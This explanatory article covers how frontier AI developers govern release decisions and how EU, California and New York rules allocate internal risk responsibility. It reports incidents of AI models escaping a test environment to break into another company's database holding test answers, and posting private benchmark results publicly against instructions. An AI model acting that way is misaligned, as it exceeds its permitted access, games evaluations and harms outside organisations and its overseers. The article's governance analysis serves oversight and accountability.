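# Internal risk governance at frontier AI developers: who is responsible, who can object, and whether it changes releases

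## What is internal risk governance at an AI developer?

Internal risk governance is the set of roles, rules and practices an organisation uses to decide what risks to take. At an AI developer, it covers decisions about whether to continue training each model, let employees use it, release it to customers or withdraw it. These decisions matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

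The harms at issue are large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. EU law uses a related term, "systemic risk," for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

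*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts aviation, where a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, with AI, where each developer applies its own thresholds in its own way. A company that sets its own standard and decides whether it has met it depends heavily on its internal organisation. It matters who is responsible for that decision, who can object to it, and whether either changes what the company releases. Published documents can show who is responsible, at least on paper, but only particular cases can show whether an objection ever stopped a release.

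### The decisions in a model's life

A developer first trains a model to predict very large amounts of text, then puts it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The company can slow or abandon training at any point, so it keeps deciding whether to continue for as long as training lasts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, and a continuing hold on the company's largest planned run while it studied the model's behaviour at smaller scale.

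In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a standing requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls the idea an "aspirational north star", but it may be of limited use as a guide. Safety cases suit mature technologies whose hazards engineers already understand. They cannot rule out unknown risks, and *Open Problems* warns that relying on them for AI may create a false sense of safety.

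Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, and it often begins well before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places it between research, where staff train and test models in isolated computing environments, and external deployment, where models reach the public. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Once a model is deployed internally, OpenAI employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same policy.

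Models used inside AI companies already do consequential work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models write over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A flaw in such a model can end up in the tools the company uses to build and check its next model.

Unreleased models can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the usual guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped the isolated environment where it was testing their hacking ability. They broke into a database that held the answers to the test at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools. Although this happened during a test and not in everyday staff use, it still affected an outside company.

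The release decision is the choice to make a model available outside the company, either fully or to selected users. A developer can open access gradually, admit only approved customers, or publish the model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters). If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can still monitor use, restrict access or withdraw the model. It cannot recall copies of the weights after publishing them.

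AI developers also withdraw models from internal use. OpenAI did this with an unreleased model earlier in 2026 after a series of incidents. In one, the model posted benchmark results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub despite instructions to keep them private. Transformer reports that the company improved its safeguards and then resumed using the model internally.

### How a test result becomes a decision

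Most large developers have written down in advance how they will make these decisions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and found twelve such policies for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add protections. Nine state conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve contain some commitment to accountability, though METR did not measure how strong those commitments are.

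OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each kind of capability it tracks. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it could open an unprecedented one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

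Testing begins with automated evaluations, and staff decide in advance what score will count as a warning. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as having experts try to elicit the dangerous behaviour. A score alone does not decide the outcome, because the group must also judge how far to trust the tests, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how harm could occur, what protects against it and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more evaluation or stronger protections.

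OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. It then extended close monitoring to all Astra activity involving tools and kept many workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It began releasing the model two days later. Some cybersecurity customers got access first and other paying customers were to follow, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, but users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access.

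The highest danger rating in OpenAI's system therefore led to a staggered release with extra protections. This fits the system's design, since its thresholds mainly trigger safeguards. *Open Problems* describes some other developers' frameworks, including Meta's from 2025, in which the consequence of crossing a threshold is "do not release" or "stop development".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's own text also contained a stricter instruction to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, when the finding was still provisional, OpenAI paused some Astra work but let workloads that met its new security requirements continue. OpenAI itself had to judge whether a partial pause was enough at that point.

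### Safety staff, executives and the board

Three groups share that judgement, with very different powers. Safety staff design and run the tests and recommend what to do, and executives make the decision. The board of directors oversees the executives, usually through committees. This role is known in EU texts as the supervisory board function.

OpenAI, for example, divides responsibility among an advisory group, its leadership and its board. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations go to the company's leadership "for final decisions". Leadership here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who can also decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary.

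The choice of verb matters in such documents. An advisory group that can only recommend may be right and unanimous and still be overruled. A board committee that oversees releases does not necessarily approve them, and even if it can review a release, it may not have seen it beforehand. In OpenAI's 2026 account of its process, the advisory group and the committee likewise "may" become involved in its determinations. The people who ran the tests tend to know most about the tests' weaknesses but cannot stop a launch, while directors can stop one but depend largely on executives and staff to tell them about problems.

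People in these different groups can also be risk owners. A risk owner runs an activity that creates a risk, such as a training programme, and must manage that risk. Companies in other industries often separate risk owners from the staff who monitor them and from the auditors who check both, an arrangement known as the three lines model.

### Why the company's own process matters

People outside a developer see little of a model before its release. *Open Problems* finds that companies have become more open about external releases in recent years, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal deployment. Some researchers suspect that those decisions are largely ungoverned. The available evidence doesn't show whether a company has no process or has one it hasn't published, which is a reason to want more disclosure.

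AI developers tend to disclose incidents late. Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that in October 2025 a model under test had uploaded a file to a public hosting service so it could cite the file in its answer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. There is no industry-wide standard for what developers should disclose or when.

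In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that will give four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unreleased models, training data and internal staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms leave the company some control over what the public learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter TheZvi, quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

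Incentives are the other reason to look inside a developer. The executive who makes the final decision on a model is usually also responsible for revenue and the company's position against its rivals, and caution can add expense and delay. OpenAI's stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to its research, Help Net Security reports, and its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That is one party's accusation in a lawsuit, but any company in this race faces pressure to do the same.

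Executives also have their own reasons for care, since a model that breaks into another firm's systems brings lawsuits and political attention. OpenAI withdrew the model that posted to GitHub even though no law required it to and doing so somewhat hindered its own research. One OpenAI employee, who posts under the name Roon, took this as a good sign for safety. The company's staff are also the only people in a position to test a model at every stage of training. Still, delay costs the developer money immediately and with certainty, while a catastrophe is uncertain and would mostly harm other people, so an executive who weighs the two honestly can still lean towards release.

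### From voluntary policies to legal duties

The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, when companies had no obligation to write one or follow it. OpenAI published its own that December (OpenAI, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, which suggests that some of those twenty companies had not kept their promise.

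Governments then began to regulate how developers manage risk. The EU's AI Act set rules for general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company and may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have passed related laws.

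OpenAI has already restated its process in a *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian law and the EU code. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's voluntary policy, which remains in use alongside it, sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths.

The state laws require companies to publish more about their safety practices but do not require those practices to meet any minimum standard, as Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told Transformer. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate.

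## What do EU and US rules require inside the company?

The eighth of the ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers how a developer organises itself to manage systemic risk. The Californian and New York laws each have one line on the subject, and the company decides what that line means in practice.

### Commitment 8 of the Code

Commitment 8 has three measures, on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

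Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and divides the work into four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including responding to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping to run the risk processes and monitoring them. Assurance means giving the board, or a similar independent body, grounds for confidence that the processes are adequate.

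The company allocates these responsibilities across five levels: the board or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an internal audit unit, and external assurance providers such as third-party auditors. The two assurance levels apply only "if available", so this part of the measure does not require a company to set up an audit unit or hire an auditor.

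Companies can allocate responsibilities to suit their own structure. The Code also describes one arrangement in detail, and a company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. Small and medium enterprises, and slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, face lighter requirements.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Lighter terms for smaller firms |
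|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more independent bodies | One board member may hold primary responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, and who delegate parts of it to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product or other core business that may create systemic risk | At least one executive with this task |
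| Assurance | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or similar, with the support of an internal audit unit or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the processes itself, for example by approving the company's assessment of its framework |

Suppose a head of research wants to train a larger model. Under this arrangement, they own the risk because the person who runs training is best placed to change it. A chief risk officer from outside research is responsible for the risk assessment. A board committee oversees the process, and the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

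The firmest rule in Commitment 8 bars one executive from both monitoring risk and running research or product. But the bar is a condition for presuming that a signatory's responsibilities are clear, not a separate duty. A signatory could in principle give one person both jobs if it persuaded the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, that its responsibilities were still clear. Measure 8.1 does not specify whom the chief risk officer reports to, who can dismiss them, or whether they can hold up a release. The terms for smaller firms do not repeat the bar, so a founder who runs research could apparently monitor its risks too. OpenAI and Google are far too large to use those terms, but a start-up with few employees and a great deal of computing power might qualify.

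Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. These resources are staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Computing power matters because safety work, such as OpenAI's expanded monitoring, competes for the same chips as training and customer service. The resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, but the Code sets no minimum budget or headcount.

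Under Measure 8.3, signatories must promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a "reasoned and balanced" way. The Code gives seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's framework to staff.
- Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
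- Incentives and sufficient independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
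- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities work-related information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

The Code gives these as examples, joined by "and/or" and with no score or pass mark, so a company does not breach Measure 8.3 merely by lacking one of them. The EU's separate whistleblower directive applies regardless of this list.

A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, but the public may see only a summary, which signatories publish "as necessary". At least once a year after a model reaches the market, the company must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, and explain any failure to follow it, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. This is the Code's most direct check on whether the roles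 exist in practice, although the company carries it out itself.

### How binding is the Code?

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code covers board committees, risk officers and culture, which Article 55 does not mention. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

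The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that, for companies that signed the Code, enforcement focuses on whether they follow it. Other companies must show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access. Commitment 8 therefore has some influence even on a company that rejected it. The Commission also promised some leeway to signatories that could not implement everything immediately,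 and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

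For models released before the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases the AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

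The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq, whose account does not mention boards, risk officers or internal audit.

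In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had breached test environments and attacked other organisations. It plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not fined either company so far.

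These proceedings could show how far EU law regulates a company's internal work before it releases a model. The AI Act contains exemptions for research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development before release. If the research exemptions turn out to be broad, signatories will still have promised to manage risk before release, but the Commission may find it hard to penalise them for failing to.

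### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The main governance duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

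A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One of them is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law does not define those practices, so a committee, a single officer or a sign-off form might all qualify. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

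The law has force mainly because a company must comply with the framework it wrote. If a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every model before release, skipping the review is a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less and write vaguely. The law only partly counters that incentive. A developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, so it cannot quietly drop a promise. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

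California law also requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. The law gives directors no role in release decisions and mentions them only in its whistleblower provisions, which require the company to share anonymous staff reports with officers and directors every quarter.

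The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, but the penalty for a single missed review would be small compared with the cost of delaying a launch.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends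 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the amended text. Its list of ten subjects that a framework must cover matches California's almost word for word, including the line on internal governance. However, New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The difference may matter if the attorney general ever has to argue that a framework is insufficient.

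New York also creates a dedicated regulator within its Department of Financial Services. This office can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it, naming their major owners and points of contact, and renew it every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. The Act gives the office no power to refuse a filing because a model seems unsafe, so the system is closer to registration than to licensing. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

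Andrew Gounardes, the New York state senator who introduced the amended text, has also proposed bills that would go further. *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks. Another bill provides for outside verifiers to check whether developers comply with their frameworks.

### Has federal law overridden the state laws?

As of early December 2026, no federal law has overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then tried to limit state laws without a statute. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House released a legislative framework in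 March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws.

The civil liberties group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state before they are decided. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

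A federal statute would be a more serious threat to state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that its original text would bar states from creating new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act covers those areas. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. Congress has not passed either version, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

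### How the three regimes compare

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | Binding | Binding |
| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
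| Internal roles | Four responsibilities across five levels (Code) | "Internal governance practices" of the company's choice | Same, with a description "in detail" |
| Separate risk executive | Condition of the Code's presumption, except for smaller firms | No rule | No rule |
| Board oversight of risk | A committee or independent body, under the Code's presumption | No rule | No rule |
| Information for the regulator | Full framework and a report on each model (Code) | Summaries of assessments of internal-use risk, normally quarterly | Same, plus a disclosure statement |
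| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

None of the three regimes requires a safety veto, which would let someone other than the chief executive stop a release. The Code comes closest, because a signatory may proceed with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. But Commitment 8 does not specify who decides this. A chief executive could do so against the chief risk officer's advice and still comply, as long as the company had followed its own criteria.

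A developer doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Under the Code, it must send the AI Office its report on a model by the time the model reaches the market, though a company acting in good faith can submit an interim version and send the full report up to 15 business days later. California and New York require a public report by the time of release.

No regime requires a formal dissent process, in which objections are recorded and the decision-maker must answer them before the model is released. The Code mentions the freedom to challenge decisions only as one example of a healthy culture. The state laws do not require companies to publicly disclose who approved a model or whether safety staff objected.

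## How can responsibility be divided so that no one checks their own work?

The Code of Practice's four responsibilities closely resemble the three lines model, which companies in many other industries use. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of audit heads in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said the same. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) cites both surveys and describes how an AI developer could adopt the model.

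### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international standards body, published the current version of the three lines model in 2020. It dropped "defence" from the old name, "three lines of defence", because the word suggested that the aim was only to control and avoid risk, according to *Explained* (2020), an article from the Chartered IIA, the institute's UK and Ireland affiliate.

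The board is at the top. It answers to shareholders and others with a stake in the organisation, decides how much risk to accept, and delegates the work and the money to managers. Below it are three kinds of role:

- People in first-line roles make and sell the product, and manage the risks of doing so. They are the risk owners.
- People in second-line roles are specialists in fields such as security, legal compliance or risk management. They help the risk owners, monitor them and challenge their judgements.
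- Internal auditors have the third-line role. They examine whether everyone else is managing risk well, and they report to the board.

Outside auditors can add a further check. The IIA says that all the roles operate at once, although the numbering suggests a series of barriers in which the second line catches what the first misses. Having risk specialists does not relieve the risk owners of their responsibility.

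The lines are less separate than the diagram suggests. Risk owners and risk specialists both belong to management, and the IIA allows a company to blend the two roles, even in one person. It describes risk specialists as "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their advice is part of management's decisions. The IIA allows but doesn't require the chief risk officer, who leads the risk specialists, to report directly to the board. Some financial regulators do require it.

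The rules for internal audit are much stricter. The board hires and dismisses the head of audit, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the head without managers present. Auditors must not make management decisions or vouch for any activity they run or have recently run. If the head of audit also takes charge of legal compliance, for example, the board needs a qualified outsider to check compliance. So the IIA's model firmly prevents only auditors from checking their own work. The Code's presumption goes further by also separating risk monitoring from research and product.

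### The three lines at an AI developer

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, assigns the first line to the people who build the models. At a research lab, these are the project leads, and at a large technology company, they are the managers of AI products. They look for ways a model could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and protect its weights from theft. Responsibility passes up through middle managers to a single executive, such as the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between two executives because each would be less clearly responsible.

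The second line consists of a risk management team and a legal and compliance team. The chief risk officer alone is accountable for the risk management process, but not for the risks themselves. The risk management team drafts policies and templates, provides expertise that researchers lack, and tracks indicators such as the number of incidents. Lawyers belong in the second line only if they advise, because the power to decide how the company complies with the law would make them risk owners.

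Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely regard themselves as responsible for risk management, and he suggests that companies should probably not give them second-line duties. Safety researchers work on risk, but those who build a safeguard also have a stake in believing that it works, which is another reason for caution about placing them in the second line.

Internal audit forms the third line. To look for risks their colleagues missed, auditors can interview research leads, attend development meetings, review the safety framework for flaws, or commission a red team (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave). Their main audience is the board's audit committee, made up mostly of part-time directors who otherwise depend on executives for information. Auditors must be independent of the managers they examine, so an audit does not count as internal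 audit just because employees carry it out. When Schuett wrote in 2023, large technology companies generally had audit units that paid little attention to AI's risks to society, while smaller research labs usually had no audit unit.

### A borderline result two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer has a safety framework that requires extra safeguards for any model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Its staff decided in advance to treat a score of 50% on a laboratory troubleshooting test as a warning. Two weeks before the planned launch, the new model scores 47%, plus or minus five points.

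The head of research owns this risk. They must first report the result promptly and unaltered, then propose a response. They could ask experts to spend longer drawing out the model's abilities, add the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold, limit access to approved customers, or delay the launch. They may also recommend launching on schedule, but must justify it.

The chief risk officer's job is to test that case. Their team asks how hard the evaluators tried and which version of the model they used. Suppose the team finds that the evaluators tested a version already trained to refuse dangerous questions. A determined user might get round the refusals, so 47% probably understates what the model can do. The chief risk officer recommends treating the model as over the threshold and sends a separate written assessment to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

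Internal audit does not decide whether the model is dangerous. Its main contribution has to come before this launch, because even a focused "rapid assurance" review takes six to eight weeks, too long to finish in time, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Auditors should already have checked that test results reach the chief risk officer unedited, that nobody can change the warning score after seeing a result, and that staff cannot release a model without the required approvals. During the two weeks, the head of audit can tell the risk committee whether the company is following its own procedure. Afterwards, auditors can examine how the company reached its decision.

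The risk committee asks whether launching would keep the company within the level of risk that the board has accepted, but it doesn't repeat the analysis. It hears from the chief risk officer and the head of audit without other executives present. It can order a delay only if the company has given it that power. The IIA's model does not give the chief risk officer a veto, and an auditor who approved launches would lose the independence to audit them.

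Now suppose the head of research is also the chief risk officer. Nobody else is responsible for questioning the 47%, so the problem with the test version may never be found. The committee receives one report, written by the person whose launch date is at stake. If the chief risk officer also runs internal audit, the committee receives two reports, but the person who wrote the risk assessment also audits it. If the chief executive chairs the risk committee, the person who decides on the launch also oversees that decision. The IIA notes that in some countries a chief executive may sit on the board or even chair it.

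Four different people can still fail to catch a problem if, as in this example, they all rely on a number that the research team produced. Schuett reports the criticism that, under the three lines model, risk specialists may not realise they see only what the risk owners choose to show them. If researchers had quietly repeated the test until the model scored 41%, the chief risk officer and the committee would have seen nothing to discuss. Only someone with access to the original test records could have noticed.

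### Designing an internal audit unit

Gomez and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact in London, set out four choices for an AI developer that wants an audit unit. They compare the options using auditing standards and experience in other industries, and have not tried them at an AI company.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. A model audit checks whether dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behaviour and whether filters block harmful answers. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can hold up a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. It also doesn't show whether a thief could steal the weights.

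A system audit covers access controls, monitoring, weight security and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills, and the findings stay valid longer because this infrastructure changes more slowly than the models do. The audit can show whether staff would notice an attempt to misuse the model, but not how often such attempts would succeed.

A governance audit examines board oversight, release approvals and who can override them. It is the cheapest kind and stays relevant longest, since reporting lines seldom change, but it can miss technical failures entirely. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company hacked in 2017, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had left known software flaws unpatched. In the imaginary launch, a governance audit would confirm that the chief risk officer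 must see the score, but it would take a model audit to find that the score was too low. Using all three kinds of audit gives the best coverage but costs the most.

In-house auditors know the company, can follow up on their findings and work inside its security perimeter. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and those recruited from the company's safety teams may be assessing controls they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before they audit those controls.

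A company can instead outsource its whole audit function. This is quick and looks more independent, but the company must share secrets with a firm that knows little about its technology and may also want to sell it consulting. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced its audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour having an in-house head of audit who controls the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees. The main drawback is that employees and outside specialists have to coordinate so that both know who is responsible for each finding.

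Under IIA standards, auditors must reassess the company's risks at least once a year, and accompanying guidance recommends doing so quarterly. Companies typically audit high-risk areas annually and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model appears roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between annual audits. Quarterly audits would narrow the gap, but each one takes weeks of interviews and document requests, often directed at the safety staff preparing the next release.

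They therefore suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent audits for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident, and quick unscheduled reviews when something unexpected happens. Software can also check some controls continuously, such as whether logs are complete. This puts less strain on staff, but the software is expensive to build and someone has to check that it works.

**What auditors may see.** Auditors normally expect unrestricted access, but at an AI developer, giving more people access to the model weights increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types.

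| Information | Examples | Security risk | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | A basis for planning audits and for establishing who decides what |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documents, test methods | Moderate | The ability to judge whether controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | Evidence of whether staff follow the procedures |
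| Technical | Weights, logs, test results, code | Highest | Direct evidence about the model, and much of the evidence about its surrounding systems |

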